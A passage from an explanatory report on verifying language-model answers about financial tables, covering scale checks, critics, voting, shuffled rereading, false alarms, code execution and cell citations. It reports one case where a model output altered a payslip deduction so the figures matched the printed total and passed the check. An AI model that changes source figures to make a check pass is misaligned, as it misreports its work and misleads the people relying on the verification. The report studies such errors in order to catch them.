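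The same test would work for the invented company. If it has eight employees, revenue of $1.2 million is $150,000 per employee, while $1.2 billion would be $150 million per employee, which is absurd for almost any business.

Staff at the SEC (2020) used a similar comparison to look for scaling errors in filings. Companies report how many common shares they have in two places, and the counts can differ a little because they are taken on different dates. A difference of more than a hundredfold, with no disclosed change in the company's share structure, pointed to an error. In some filings, one number had three more zeros than the other.

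Ratios provide another check. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026) describes a rule that recalculates reported percentages and per-share amounts from the underlying figures, allowing for rounding. The invented company's operating margin is −40 ÷ 1,200, or −3.3%. If the report states that margin and a model reads the operating result as 40, the recalculated margin is 3.3% and the check fails. Checking the margin can't catch a wrong unit, because the factor cancels out, but checking the loss per share can if the number of shares is right.

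Checks on plausible ranges are good at catching thousandfold errors but poor at catching most others. For a company with revenue of 1,200, an operating result of 40 is as plausible as −40, so a range check would miss a flipped sign. It would also miss last year's revenue of 1,000 reported as this year's. Narrower ranges would catch more of these errors but would also flag companies that had an unusual year, when an accurate reading probably matters most.

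A program could also search the page for a unit note such as "in thousands" and compare it with the scale in the answer. Nearly all the questions in Nandula's test on company filings came with a page that stated the unit, so this check would rarely lack a note. It would have to handle exceptions such as "except per share amounts", and no published test seems to show how well it would work.

### When a language model sets up the check

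Writing rules by hand is slow when every document has a different layout. Shu, Wang and colleagues, in *LAVA* (2025), describe a system from the Canadian bank BMO in which a language model sets up the arithmetic. The system checks whether documents in mortgage applications, such as payslips and tax forms, follow the bank's rules. It works in four stages:

1. It selects the relevant documents and rules.
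2. It converts each document into text with markup that preserves the layout of tables and forms.
3. It decides whether each rule needs arithmetic, and adds definitions of specialist terms.
4. It applies the rule. For arithmetic, the model writes a formula with figures from the document, and a separate program calculates the result.

A second model checks that the formula fits the rule, and the system can retry up to twice. The researchers tested several dozen rules from the bank's staff on about 1,000 scanned documents, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

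The researchers compared LAVA with the same model working from cleaned-up text, without the layout markup or the separate calculator. These were the error rates on rules that required arithmetic:

| Error | Simple sums, text only | Simple sums, LAVA | Sums with conditions, text only | Sums with conditions, LAVA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented evidence or wrong formula | 5% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
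| Wrong calculation | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong verdict on an unusual case | 43% | 11% | 86% | 8% |

A sum with conditions might require the model to round to two decimal places, or to use the printed total for deductions if there is one. Unusual cases, such as missing values or odd combinations of fields, made up 10% to 25% of the test.

Shu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. For sums with conditions, removing the calculator and its checking loop raised the share of outputs that didn't exactly match the right answer from 7% to 56%. The share was 66% when they kept the calculator but gave the model only page images, which it had trouble reading, instead of the extracted text.

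The bank's documents are private and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. LAVA also tests whether a document's figures are consistent with each other, which is a different task from checking another model's answer about the document. Its failures are still relevant because any checker that relies on a model to choose the figures can also misread them.

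In one of the paper's examples, a payslip listed earnings of 1,625.00, 32.50 and 5.94, a subtotal of 1,663.44, and an adjustment of −38.44. The printed total, 1,625.00, was correct. The faulty output counted the subtotal as another payment and treated the adjustment as positive. This gave a total of 3,365.32, and the output flagged the payslip as wrong. The gap of 1,740.32 equals the subtotal plus twice the adjustment, as the algebra predicts for a double count and a flipped sign.

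In a more worrying example, the five deductions on a payslip added up to 7,733.44, but the printed total was 7,633.44. A correct output would have reported the mismatch. The faulty output changed one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50, so the sum matched the printed total and the payslip passed. A calculator can't catch this error, because the altered figures do add up. A program that searches the payslip for each number in the formula would catch it, because 560.50 doesn't appear there.

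## Second readings: critics, repeated answers and other models

An arithmetic check can't show whether an answer came from the FY2025 or the FY2024 column, because both columns add up. Someone has to reread the table and compare it with the answer, and a language model can do this for a few cents. The model that gave the answer can review it or try again from the start, or a different model can check it. A second reading is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake and doesn't raise so many false alarms that people stop looking at them.

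### Asking the same model again

In self-review, the simplest method, the model answers, rereads the table alongside its answer, then keeps or changes it. Reasoning models often do this unprompted. Self-review removes some errors, but a model can repeat its first mistake, as Qwen3-8B did with the cycling results. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* cites earlier research finding that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

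In majority voting, a program asks the model the same question several times in separate conversations and takes the most common answer. The attempts can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

Suppose a model reads the sign of the operating result correctly in 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Three attempts give a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

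0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The vote raises accuracy from 60% to about 65%. But if the model reads the sign correctly in only 40% of attempts, the vote lowers accuracy to about 35%. Voting therefore reduces occasional misreadings but makes a misreading more common if the model already makes it most of the time.

### A critic that filters answers

A critic is a model that checks another model's answer against the table. Yang and colleagues first used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a critic to filter answers:

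1. The answering model writes eight responses to a question.
2. The critic looks for miscited or missing table values in each response.
3. A program keeps the responses with the fewest errors.
4. The program picks one of these at random, or takes a majority vote among them.

The critic doesn't pick a winner, because several responses can cite the table correctly and still reach different answers through later mistakes in reasoning.

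The results below are for questions where the filter could make a difference, because at least one of the eight responses had a referencing error and at least one had none. These made up about a third of the Wikipedia table questions for Qwen3-8B.

| Model and test | Single answer | Vote | Filter | Filter, then vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia tables | 64.6% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 73.5% |
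| Distill-Qwen-7B, Wikipedia tables | 49.5% | 62.1% | 61.8% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Wikipedia tables | 57.0% | 64.1% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 54.6% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 41.1% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, FinQA | 39.5% | 44.9% | 42.3% | 46.8% |

Voting needs no critic, and for two of the three models it did about as well as the filter. Combining the two worked best every time. On Wikipedia tables, adding the filter to a vote raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. On FinQA, the test based on company earnings reports, it added only 0.6 to 1.9 points, although Qwen3-8B made far more referencing errors there. More than half of the model's FinQA responses that contained an error still reached the right answer, which limits how much a critic can raise the score.

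### Resampling a faulty passage

Writing eight full responses takes a lot of computation when each one is long, so Yang and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the critic checks each passage while the response is still being written. The program again splits the response at each "Wait". If the critic finds a referencing error, the model rewrites the passage, or the whole response if necessary, up to a limit of eight tries. It then moves on to the next passage. This stops an early misreading from carrying over into later passages.

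The largest accuracy gain was 11.96 points, from 54.77% to 66.73%, for Distill-Qwen-7B on the general table test TableBench. Qwen3-8B gained 1.80 points on Wikipedia tables and 0.43 points on FinQA, or five more correct answers out of 1,147. Each answering model stayed the same throughout, so it could read these cells correctly but sometimes didn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that referencing errors are largely avoidable.

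These gains are close to a best case, because the critic had the correct answer to every question. In one example, it correctly attributed a wrong answer to a calculation error. But a critic that has the correct answer will search a wrong response harder for errors, so both methods favour right answers more than they could in real use, where the critic wouldn't have the answers.

### A small critic with no answer key

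Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to test what a critic can do without the answers. They first trained it on 2,000 passages labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more, with a reward for each correct verdict.

They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really contain an error) and recall:

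F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Training raised the critic's F1 from 69.51% to 78.16%. Half of the 3,600 test passages contained an error, so flagging every passage would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model's score.

In normal use, far fewer than half of passages contain an error. If the trained critic's precision and recall on the test were both 78%, it flagged about 22% of the correct passages. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 passages contained an error, it would catch 39 of them and raise just over 200 false alarms. That many false alarms would annoy users if they were shown as warnings. In resampling, a false alarm only leads to another attempt, so a mediocre critic can still be useful.

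With this critic, resampling cut the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with a referencing error from 14.04% to 10.08% on Wikipedia tables, and accuracy rose from 77.14% to 78.25%. Telling the model to be careful lowered the error rate only to 12.50%. Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate started higher and fell further, from 46.04% to 30.59%. On FinQA, however, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell only from 33.57% to 31.21%, and it answered three more questions correctly. The critic was trained on Wikipedia tables, and one trained on company accounts might do better.

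Yang and colleagues also trained a version on artificial errors, made by swapping values between rows or columns and by deleting rows. It did well on data similar to its training data but worse on FinQA and on Llama 4 Scout's responses. Real misreadings evidently differ from random swaps, which is a reason for caution about any checker trained or tested only on errors inserted by a program.

### Rereading shuffled copies

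The same model can also read the same table in a different order. Models find faulty rows more easily in some positions than in others, so a row that escapes notice in one copy may stand out in another. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* builds a workflow on this idea:

1. A program makes five copies of the table, each with its rows in a new random order.
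2. The model inspects each copy in a separate conversation and lists rows that look faulty and matter to the question.
3. The program matches these to the original rows and merges the five lists.
4. The model receives the original table with the merged list, and checks every suspect row against the table. It corrects a value if the evidence supports a single correction, drops the row if it is unusable, and otherwise leaves it alone.
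5. The model answers the question, using code.

The workflow looks for errors that are already in the table, such as missing values or inconsistent formats, rather than for the model's own misreadings. The researchers tested it on 313 questions:

| Model | With code only | Full workflow | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% | 18.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% | 10.9 |
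| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 Mini's gain could be due to chance. The other gains are too large for that, but the workflow adds extra readings, shuffling and detailed repair instructions together. The researchers ran separate controls with Qwen Plus to separate their effects. The model answered 57.5% of the questions correctly with the repair instructions but no list of suspect rows, 60.7% with a list from five readings of the table in its original order, and 64.9% with a list from five shuffled copies.

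Shuffling clearly helped the model find errors. The merged list included every relevant faulty row for 78.7% of the tables when the copies were shuffled, and for 58.9% when they weren't. The 4.2-point effect on the final answers could be due to chance. The instructions mattered at least as much. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 58.5% when the researchers kept the shuffled lists but replaced the detailed instructions with general ones. Even when the list was complete, Qwen Plus got 39 of 111 answers wrong.

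The figures also show that one model's readings tend to miss the same errors. A single shuffled reading found every relevant error in 45.5% of the tables. If all the tables were equally hard and the readings missed errors independently, five readings together would find every error in at least 95% of them (1 − 0.545⁵). The actual figure was 78.7%, and some errors were missed in all five readings.

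False alarms also recurred across readings. When the researchers kept only rows that at least two of the five readings had flagged, precision rose only from 72.5% to 73.6%, and the share of tables with a complete list fell by almost ten points. If the false alarms had been random, this filter would have removed most of them.

A direct test for column swaps would be to exchange the two year columns of an income statement, headings included, and ask the model the same question a second time. The exchange doesn't change the accounts, so if the model reports a loss for FY2025 from one version and a profit from the other, at least one of the readings is wrong. Shuffling the rows would be risky, because a subtotal such as gross profit belongs below the lines it sums.

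### Checkers that flag correct statements

A second model may catch errors that the first keeps making, but it can also flag errors where there are none. Panda gave language models the same task as the fixed-rule program for company accounts, to decide whether a set of financial statements was consistent. The models received 43 correct sets, 62 sets with one visible figure changed, and a checklist of relationships to verify.

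| Model | Faulty sets flagged (of 62) | Correct sets flagged (of 43) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others | 62 | 43 |

The seven others were MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They flagged every statement, so their verdicts carried no information. Including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements.

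Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between the figures shown, so poor arithmetic was not the cause. The statements were simplified and left out many lines. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion, while the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the statement didn't list, such as prepaid expenses, and GPT-4.1 reported the difference as an error. The fixed-rule program had failed in the same way when Panda extended it to 30 rules.

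The prompt made this mistake more likely. Its checklist included a check that cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and for most large companies they don't. A model that follows the checklist literally will find a discrepancy in almost any simplified statement. The prompt had an instruction to flag only genuine errors, but no mention that lines might be missing. Panda has written a version that adds this but hasn't reported results for it yet. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every correct set without a checklist, so the checklist can't be the whole explanation.

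Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also limited evidence, because many of the altered figures had decimals that made them easy to spot, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a company would, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79.0% of the errors, or 49 of 62. It still raised no false alarms on the 43 correct sets, but with so few sets, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

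This test gives little reason to expect fewer false alarms from newer models, though they should be better at spotting errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than Claude Sonnet 4, flagged everything. Anyone who wants to use a model as a checker should first test it, with the intended prompt, on statements known to be correct.

A complete statement would probably cause fewer alarms of this kind. The task also differs from checking an answer against a table, so these rates don't apply directly to a critic. But a critic that receives only an extract of a table may make the same mistake, reporting a figure as invented because its row is missing from the extract.

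### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a firm has 1,000 sets of statements, of which 20 contain an error. A checker with full recall and a false positive rate of 95% flags all 20 faulty sets and 95% of the 980 correct ones:

20 + 0.95 × 980 = 951

About one flag in 48 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to look into each flag, the work takes about 159 hours. Checking all 1,000 sets without a model would take 167 hours, so the model saves one working day. The model is cheap to run. Panda paid roughly $1 to $5 to run most of the models on 108 sets.

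These are the results for the same 1,000 sets at other rates from the test:

| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full recall, 95% false positives | 20 | 0 | 931 |
| Gemma 3 27B's rates | 10 | 10 | 205 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's rates, rounded figures | 16 | 4 | 0 |

If Claude Sonnet 4's actual false positive rate were 8%, it would raise about 78 false flags instead of zero. A person could still review that many, but most flags would be false, since the model would find only 16 errors at that recall.

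### Errors in longer documents and spreadsheets

False alarms matter less when a person can dismiss them quickly. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) argue that even an imprecise model can help, because inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to confirm. Experts told them that checking the tables in one financial report took about four hours on average.

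Their main test uses 375 long documents, mostly financial and economic reports, and a finance expert planted one inconsistency in each. In one example, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 and the table gives it as $38,813,163. GPT-5, the best model, found 64% of the planted inconsistencies.

GPT-5 also found mistakes that nobody had planted. It made 196 suggestions on 50 computational linguistics papers, and Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of them (69%) to be real inconsistencies. That is about one false alarm for every two real finds, a far better ratio than in Panda's test. Half of the papers were chosen because their authors had later corrected an inconsistency, so the share of suggestions that are real might be lower for more carefully checked documents.

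He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested older models on 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The hardest group, which they call financial reasoning errors, includes contradictions between text and tables, such as a report that claims growth of 10.9% above a table showing 5.7%. They also gave people the task:

| Financial reasoning errors | Precision | Recall |
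|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 23% |
| People | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than people did, but nearly three in four of its flags counted as wrong. In one case, it flagged 2025 as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year. Some of the low precision comes from strict scoring, because a flag counted as correct only if the model also named the right type of error. GPT-4o got no credit for spotting "square meters per day" as a measure of waste burned, because it called this a format error rather than a unit error.

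The comparison may also favour GPT-4o, because He and colleagues used it to write the planted errors and to screen out unsuitable ones before experts reviewed the rest. Errors that GPT-4o couldn't recognise were therefore less likely to reach the test. The researchers left out balance sheets and income statements because they thought verifying them often requires a company's historical data.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-FinTables*, study tables closer to the kind in which silent inversions do the most harm. They collected 103,395 real and deliberately altered tables to test whether models detect problems such as a total that doesn't match its parts. They split the job into smaller tasks, which should help distinguish models that can detect a problem from those that can also locate the cell. They conclude that current models have "only partial competence".

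Spreadsheet formulas can also contain errors. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) includes two workbooks with planted mistakes among its tasks. One is a simple profit and loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with inconsistent fixed costs, a wrong calculation of the cost of goods sold, and a profit formula that leaves out fixed costs. The last mistake could make a loss look like a profit even if a model reads the sheet correctly. The other workbook classifies triangles and has four faulty formulas, one of which uses "or" instead of "and".

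A model earns one point for finding each faulty triangle formula and another for fixing it. The scoring rules mention no deduction for flagging a correct formula, so a model that called every formula wrong would get all four detection points. Panda's results show why such a deduction is needed. Across all the tasks, Thorne found that models from 2025 handled simple requests well but often gave plausible but wrong results on multi-step ones.

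### When two models make the same mistake

If two models from different companies both report an operating profit of $40,000, most people would take that as strong confirmation. How strong it is depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Let r be the share of questions that both models answer correctly, and s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. When the models agree, the chance that they are wrong is:

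s ÷ (r + s)

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If there are five equally likely wrong cells, both pick the same wrong cell on only 0.2% of questions. The table compares this with two cases in which their errors overlap.

| Overlap in errors | Questions on which they agree | Wrong when they agree |
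|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 81.2% | 0.2% |
| Half of each model's errors are the same | 90% | 5.6% |
| All errors are the same | 100% | 10% |

Agreement between the models is strong evidence in the first case but adds no evidence in the last, where an answer that both models support is just as likely to be wrong as an answer from one.

There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Seven models from four companies gave Panda identical verdicts on all 105 sets of statements, flagging every one. The explanations from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resembled GPT-4.1's, with the same confusion about missing lines. A firm that required all three to agree before acting on a flag would have removed almost no false alarms. In the test on hidden figures in annual reports, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also gave the same wrong price for the stake in the shopping centre.

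A critic can also pick up an error from the answer it is checking, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the Soviet Union's medals.

These examples show that shared errors happen, but not how often. Panda's verdicts are also an extreme case, because every model received the same incomplete statements and misleading checklist. Neither Panda nor Yang and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong cell. This would be easy to measure by giving several models the same tables, recording the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and counting the matches.

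Wrong answers about financial tables probably overlap more than the independent case assumes, because a table rarely has five equally plausible wrong cells. For a question about the FY2025 operating result, the FY2024 figure is the obvious wrong choice, and a sign flip can produce only one wrong value. An ambiguous label, such as "FY2025" for a fiscal year that ends in March, can mislead any model in the same way.

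The two models may also share a faulty input. If a converter has turned a loss, shown as a red 40, into a plain "40", every model that reads the converted text will report a profit, and adding more models only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

Changing what the second reader receives may therefore help more than changing the model. In the shuffled-copy test, Qwen Plus found errors that it had missed in five readings of the original order. For the invented company, the second reader could work from an image of the page, where the 40 is still red. It should also give its own figure before it sees the first answer, so that a program can compare the two.

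## Reading through code, linking figures to cells, and human review

A second reader can catch some errors, but it still reads the table as a language model does. With code, the model instead writes a short program that names a row and a column, and the computer fetches the number and does any arithmetic. Ravnik and colleagues think reliable systems will probably need to separate understanding a document from calculating with it in this way.

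### What code fixes and what stays silent

Once a program has loaded the invented company's income statement, a model can get the FY2025 operating result with one line of Python:

```
table.loc["Operating profit or loss", "FY2025"]
```

When the computer works out 300 − 150 − 190, it returns −40. It doesn't miscopy digits, skip a row in a long sum or lose the minus sign. If the model's code refers to a column that doesn't exist, such as "FY2026", the program stops with an error, so that mistake isn't silent.

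But if the model writes "FY2024", the program returns 20 and raises no error, because that column exists. Choosing columns by position is riskier still. Python counts from zero, so if the model uses column 1 for the first column of figures, the program returns the second, which holds FY2024.

Converting text to numbers causes sign errors. If the figure came from a PDF, the program may hold it as the text "(40)", and Python can't calculate with that. A common fix is to remove everything except the digits:

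```
float("(40)".strip("()"))
```

This returns 40, which turns the loss into a profit. Treating every bracketed figure as negative avoids that error but can cause another. If the program stores selling expenses as −150 and administrative expenses as −190, and the model's formula subtracts them from gross profit, the result is 300 + 150 + 190 = 640. The arithmetic is correct, but the program reports a profit of $640,000 when the company actually lost $40,000.

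A program can also leave out losses altogether. The Python library pandas, which many models use for tables, has a setting that replaces any text it can't convert to a number with a missing value, and its sum function skips missing values by default. Suppose three divisions report results of 60, 30 and (110), in thousands of dollars. The correct total is a loss of 20. With that setting, the program drops the (110) and returns a profit of 90.

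Even if the program returns −40, the model can still call the figure a profit when it writes the sentence. If the program prints the whole table instead of one cell, the model has to find the figure by reading, as it would without code.

Code does leave a record of which data the model selected. Anyone who opens the program can see that it selected "FY2024", whereas an answer read directly from text shows no such choice. The record helps only if the product displays the code and the user, or another program, checks it.

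### Accuracy with and without code

Dutta and colleagues tested the same two models on the same questions with and without the ability to run Python. These are the results when the prompt contained the table as text:

| Model and table | Without code | With code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, intact | 87.98% | 87.55% |
| GPT-5.4, intact | 81.42% | 83.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, damaged | 72.46% | 78.85% |
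| GPT-5.4, damaged | 60.87% | 65.02% |

Code didn't help Claude on intact tables, where its scores with and without code differed by only one or two questions. These were short Wikipedia tables, and a strong model can probably do most of the counting and adding without code. Claude's remaining errors may come from misunderstanding the question or choosing the wrong cells, which code doesn't prevent.

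On damaged tables, code helped Claude most with problems that a program can repair in a whole column at once. With code, its accuracy rose from 76% to 90% on tables with swapped decimal and thousands separators, from 67% to 79% on tables with confused similar-looking characters, and from 38% to 52% on tables with columns shifted up or down.

On rows shifted sideways, GPT-5.4 gave 41 correct answers out of 56 with code, compared with 48 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that a program selecting the "Year" column takes whatever is under that heading, even if one row has a country there. A model reading the row as text is more likely to detect the error.

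Code and a warning about damage worked better together than either did alone. The warning raised GPT-5.4's score from 60.87% to 64.23% without code, and from 65.02% to 74.11% with code.

Code matters more when a question needs a lot of calculation, as in the experiment on repaired tables, where three cheaper models did far worse without it.

### A payroll test

In *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems*, Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where better instructions stop being enough. They made five payroll files with 100 invented employees each. The simplest required only multiplying hours by an hourly rate. The hardest involved taxes in several states, foreign currencies, and overtime rates that depended on bonuses. Each model had to return every employee's net pay.

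On the three easier files, a one-sentence request was enough for 99% to 100% accuracy. For the two harder ones, the researchers tried four prompts, from that one sentence to a full set of formulas. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents:

| Model | Second-hardest, one sentence | Second-hardest, formulas | Hardest, one sentence | Hardest, formulas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5 Auto | 85% | 100% | 0% | 29% |
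| Perplexity Pro | 85% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok Auto | 12% | 99% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More instruction didn't always help. GPT 5 Auto fell from 85% to 66% on the second-hardest file when the prompt explained the columns or described the steps in words, and recovered only when the prompt included formulas. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the shortest prompt.

GPT 5 Auto and Perplexity Pro each scored 85% with the one-sentence prompt and had an average error of $9.17. They probably misapplied the same rule to the same 15 employees. If so, comparing the two models' answers would not have exposed any of these errors.

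Maclean and colleagues conclude that running a program makes complex payroll calculations much more reliable. That may well be true, but they compared only the four prompts and did not separately test running code. The best evidence for their conclusion is indirect. Even with the formulas supplied, which left mostly calculation, three of the four models failed on the hardest file.

Formulas also have to be right. The researchers' most detailed prompt includes one that takes gross pay in US dollars, subtracts taxes, and multiplies the result by the exchange rate. But according to their description, the gross pay figure has already been converted. A program that followed the formula literally would convert gross pay twice and give no warning.

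### The right number with the wrong meaning

In the more recent *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested agents for the errors that remain when a program does the arithmetic. They gave three agents 540 questions about 2,163 documents, mostly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each question, the model searched the documents, quoted the lines it needed, and chose a scale and a formula. A separate program then evaluated the formula, and the model wrote a short report.

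The researchers checked the numbers in each report in three ways:

- **Value:** do the digits match the source, and is any arithmetic correct?
- **Binding:** does the number belong to the company, item, period and unit that the report gives?
- **Support:** is the cited source authoritative, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

Some questions concerned ordinary financial statements. Others concerned Form 13F, in which large investment managers list their shareholdings. These are the shares of checked numbers that passed:

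| Agent and filing | Value | Binding | Support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5, statements | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, statements | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, statements | 91.6% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Form 13F | 97.9% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Form 13F | 97.7% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Form 13F | 92.9% | 65.4% | 57.3% |

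In financial statements, only 1.8% of Claude's numbers and 0.7% of GPT's passed the value check but had the wrong meaning. Form 13F is harder because important rules aren't printed beside the figures. For example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars until early January 2023 and in whole dollars afterwards.

Questions about groups of related managers caused the most trouble. Asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing listed 256 as one member firm's holding, but the group held 2,854,645 shares. Searching the filing for "256" would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

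Some errors were of kinds that can occur in any set of accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million". DeepSeek took a debt figure of 7,832 from Microsoft's first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026. The correct figure was 9,227.

The value check ignored signs, so the researchers counted reversed directions separately. Of 350 numbers that passed the value check and came with a direction, such as "fell by", 20 (nearly 6%) had the opposite direction to the reference answer. This is one of the few such counts for recent models. All 20 also failed the binding check, so some may have come from comparing the wrong figures rather than from misreading a sign.

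The percentages depend on a scoring program that needed a lot of correction. Fixing its bugs raised Claude's overall binding score from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst later checked a sample and put the rate for all three agents at 88.0%, compared with the program's 90.6%. The program also left 37% of the numbers in Claude's reports unscored, mostly because it had no reference data for the cited source.

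### Three forms of source link

A source link points from a figure in an answer to the place the figure came from. It can be a cell address, a pair of quoted labels or a box drawn on an image of the page.

In the invented company's spreadsheet, the FY2025 operating loss is in cell B9 and the FY2024 profit is in C9. A cell address is exact, but a reader can't tell from "C9" that it is the wrong year, and the address may point to another figure after someone inserts a row. The labels "Operating profit or loss, FY2025" are easier to check but can be ambiguous, as in the fund spreadsheet with two columns headed "Date". A box marking the figure on the page lets the reader see brackets, red type and nearby notes as printed.

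A link's reliability depends on how the product creates it. If the program that fetched −40 also records the cell's address, the link leads to the cell that the program used, even if that was the wrong cell for the question. If a model answers first and then writes an address, the address is another prediction and can be wrong even when the answer is right.

Models are often bad at this second task. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ViTaB-A*, gave open models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked only for the cells that supported it. They tested each format on 200 tables. These are averages for four small models with about 4 billion parameters each:

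| Format | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Markdown | 26% | 72% | 30% |
| Image | 34% | 61% | 44% |
| JSON | 1% | 6% | 26% |

In a separate test, the same models answered about half of the questions correctly, so they could often find an answer without being able to cite its cell. With Markdown and images, they were much better at citing rows than columns. In a financial statement, they would often cite the right line but the wrong year.

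The models got the row right 72% of the time in Markdown but 6% of the time in JSON, a text format that usually repeats the column name beside each value. The JSON result is suspiciously low. The models may have started counting rows from a different place, an error that can affect any address that depends on counting.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide to which links need checking. With a plain prompt and Markdown tables, Gemma 3's stated confidence averaged 86%, but only 13% of its citations were correct. Alqurnawi and colleagues tested models with up to 38 billion parameters, but no leading commercial models.

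### Better links, and links to the wrong phrase

More careful procedures can improve citations considerably. Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TraceBack*, divided the job into five steps:

1. A model selects the columns needed for the answer.
2. It writes a filter that keeps only the relevant rows.
3. It splits the question into smaller ones.
4. It finds the cells that answer each smaller question.
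5. It attaches those cells to the phrases they support.

They tested the system on 513 questions about tables in airlines' annual reports, mostly using GPT-4o. Precision is the share of cited cells that people had marked as relevant, and recall is the share of relevant cells that the system cited.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask for the cells, with examples | 2% | 4% |
| Search for likely rows, then ask | 32% | 67% |
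| All five steps | 52% | 95% |
| The same system without the first two steps | 86% | 93% |

The full system found nearly all the relevant cells, but about half of the cells it cited were unnecessary. Skipping the first two steps would have been better on these tables, although it made the results worse on Wikipedia tables.

When GPT-4o had only examples to follow, it found 94% of the relevant columns but 4% of the relevant rows, the opposite of the pattern in *ViTaB-A*. The airline tables have several layers of headings, so the model may have miscounted where the data began. Quoting the row label would avoid this miscounting.

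A citation can contain all the right cells and still be wrong. Suppose an answer mentions "a profit in FY2025 after a loss in FY2024" and cites both B9 and C9. Both cells are relevant, but the answer has swapped them. Anvekar and colleagues designed their data to link each phrase to its own cells for this reason, but their published precision and recall compare only the sets of cells. Swapping cells between phrases therefore wouldn't lower the scores.

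### Boxes on the page

Drawing a box around a figure is harder for models than naming the page it is on. *Intersection over union*, the usual measure of a box's accuracy, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the cells for FY2025 and FY2024 are the same size, a box around both scores 50% against the correct FY2025 box, and a box around FY2024 alone scores zero.

In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a test of extracting information from document images, models often gave the correct text but marked the wrong place with a box. The best average score was 14.4%, although the best model chose the right page 84.3% of the time. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) compared models' boxes with people's and scored the match from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.065 and Qwen3-VL-30B 0.089, while people scored 0.602 against one another.

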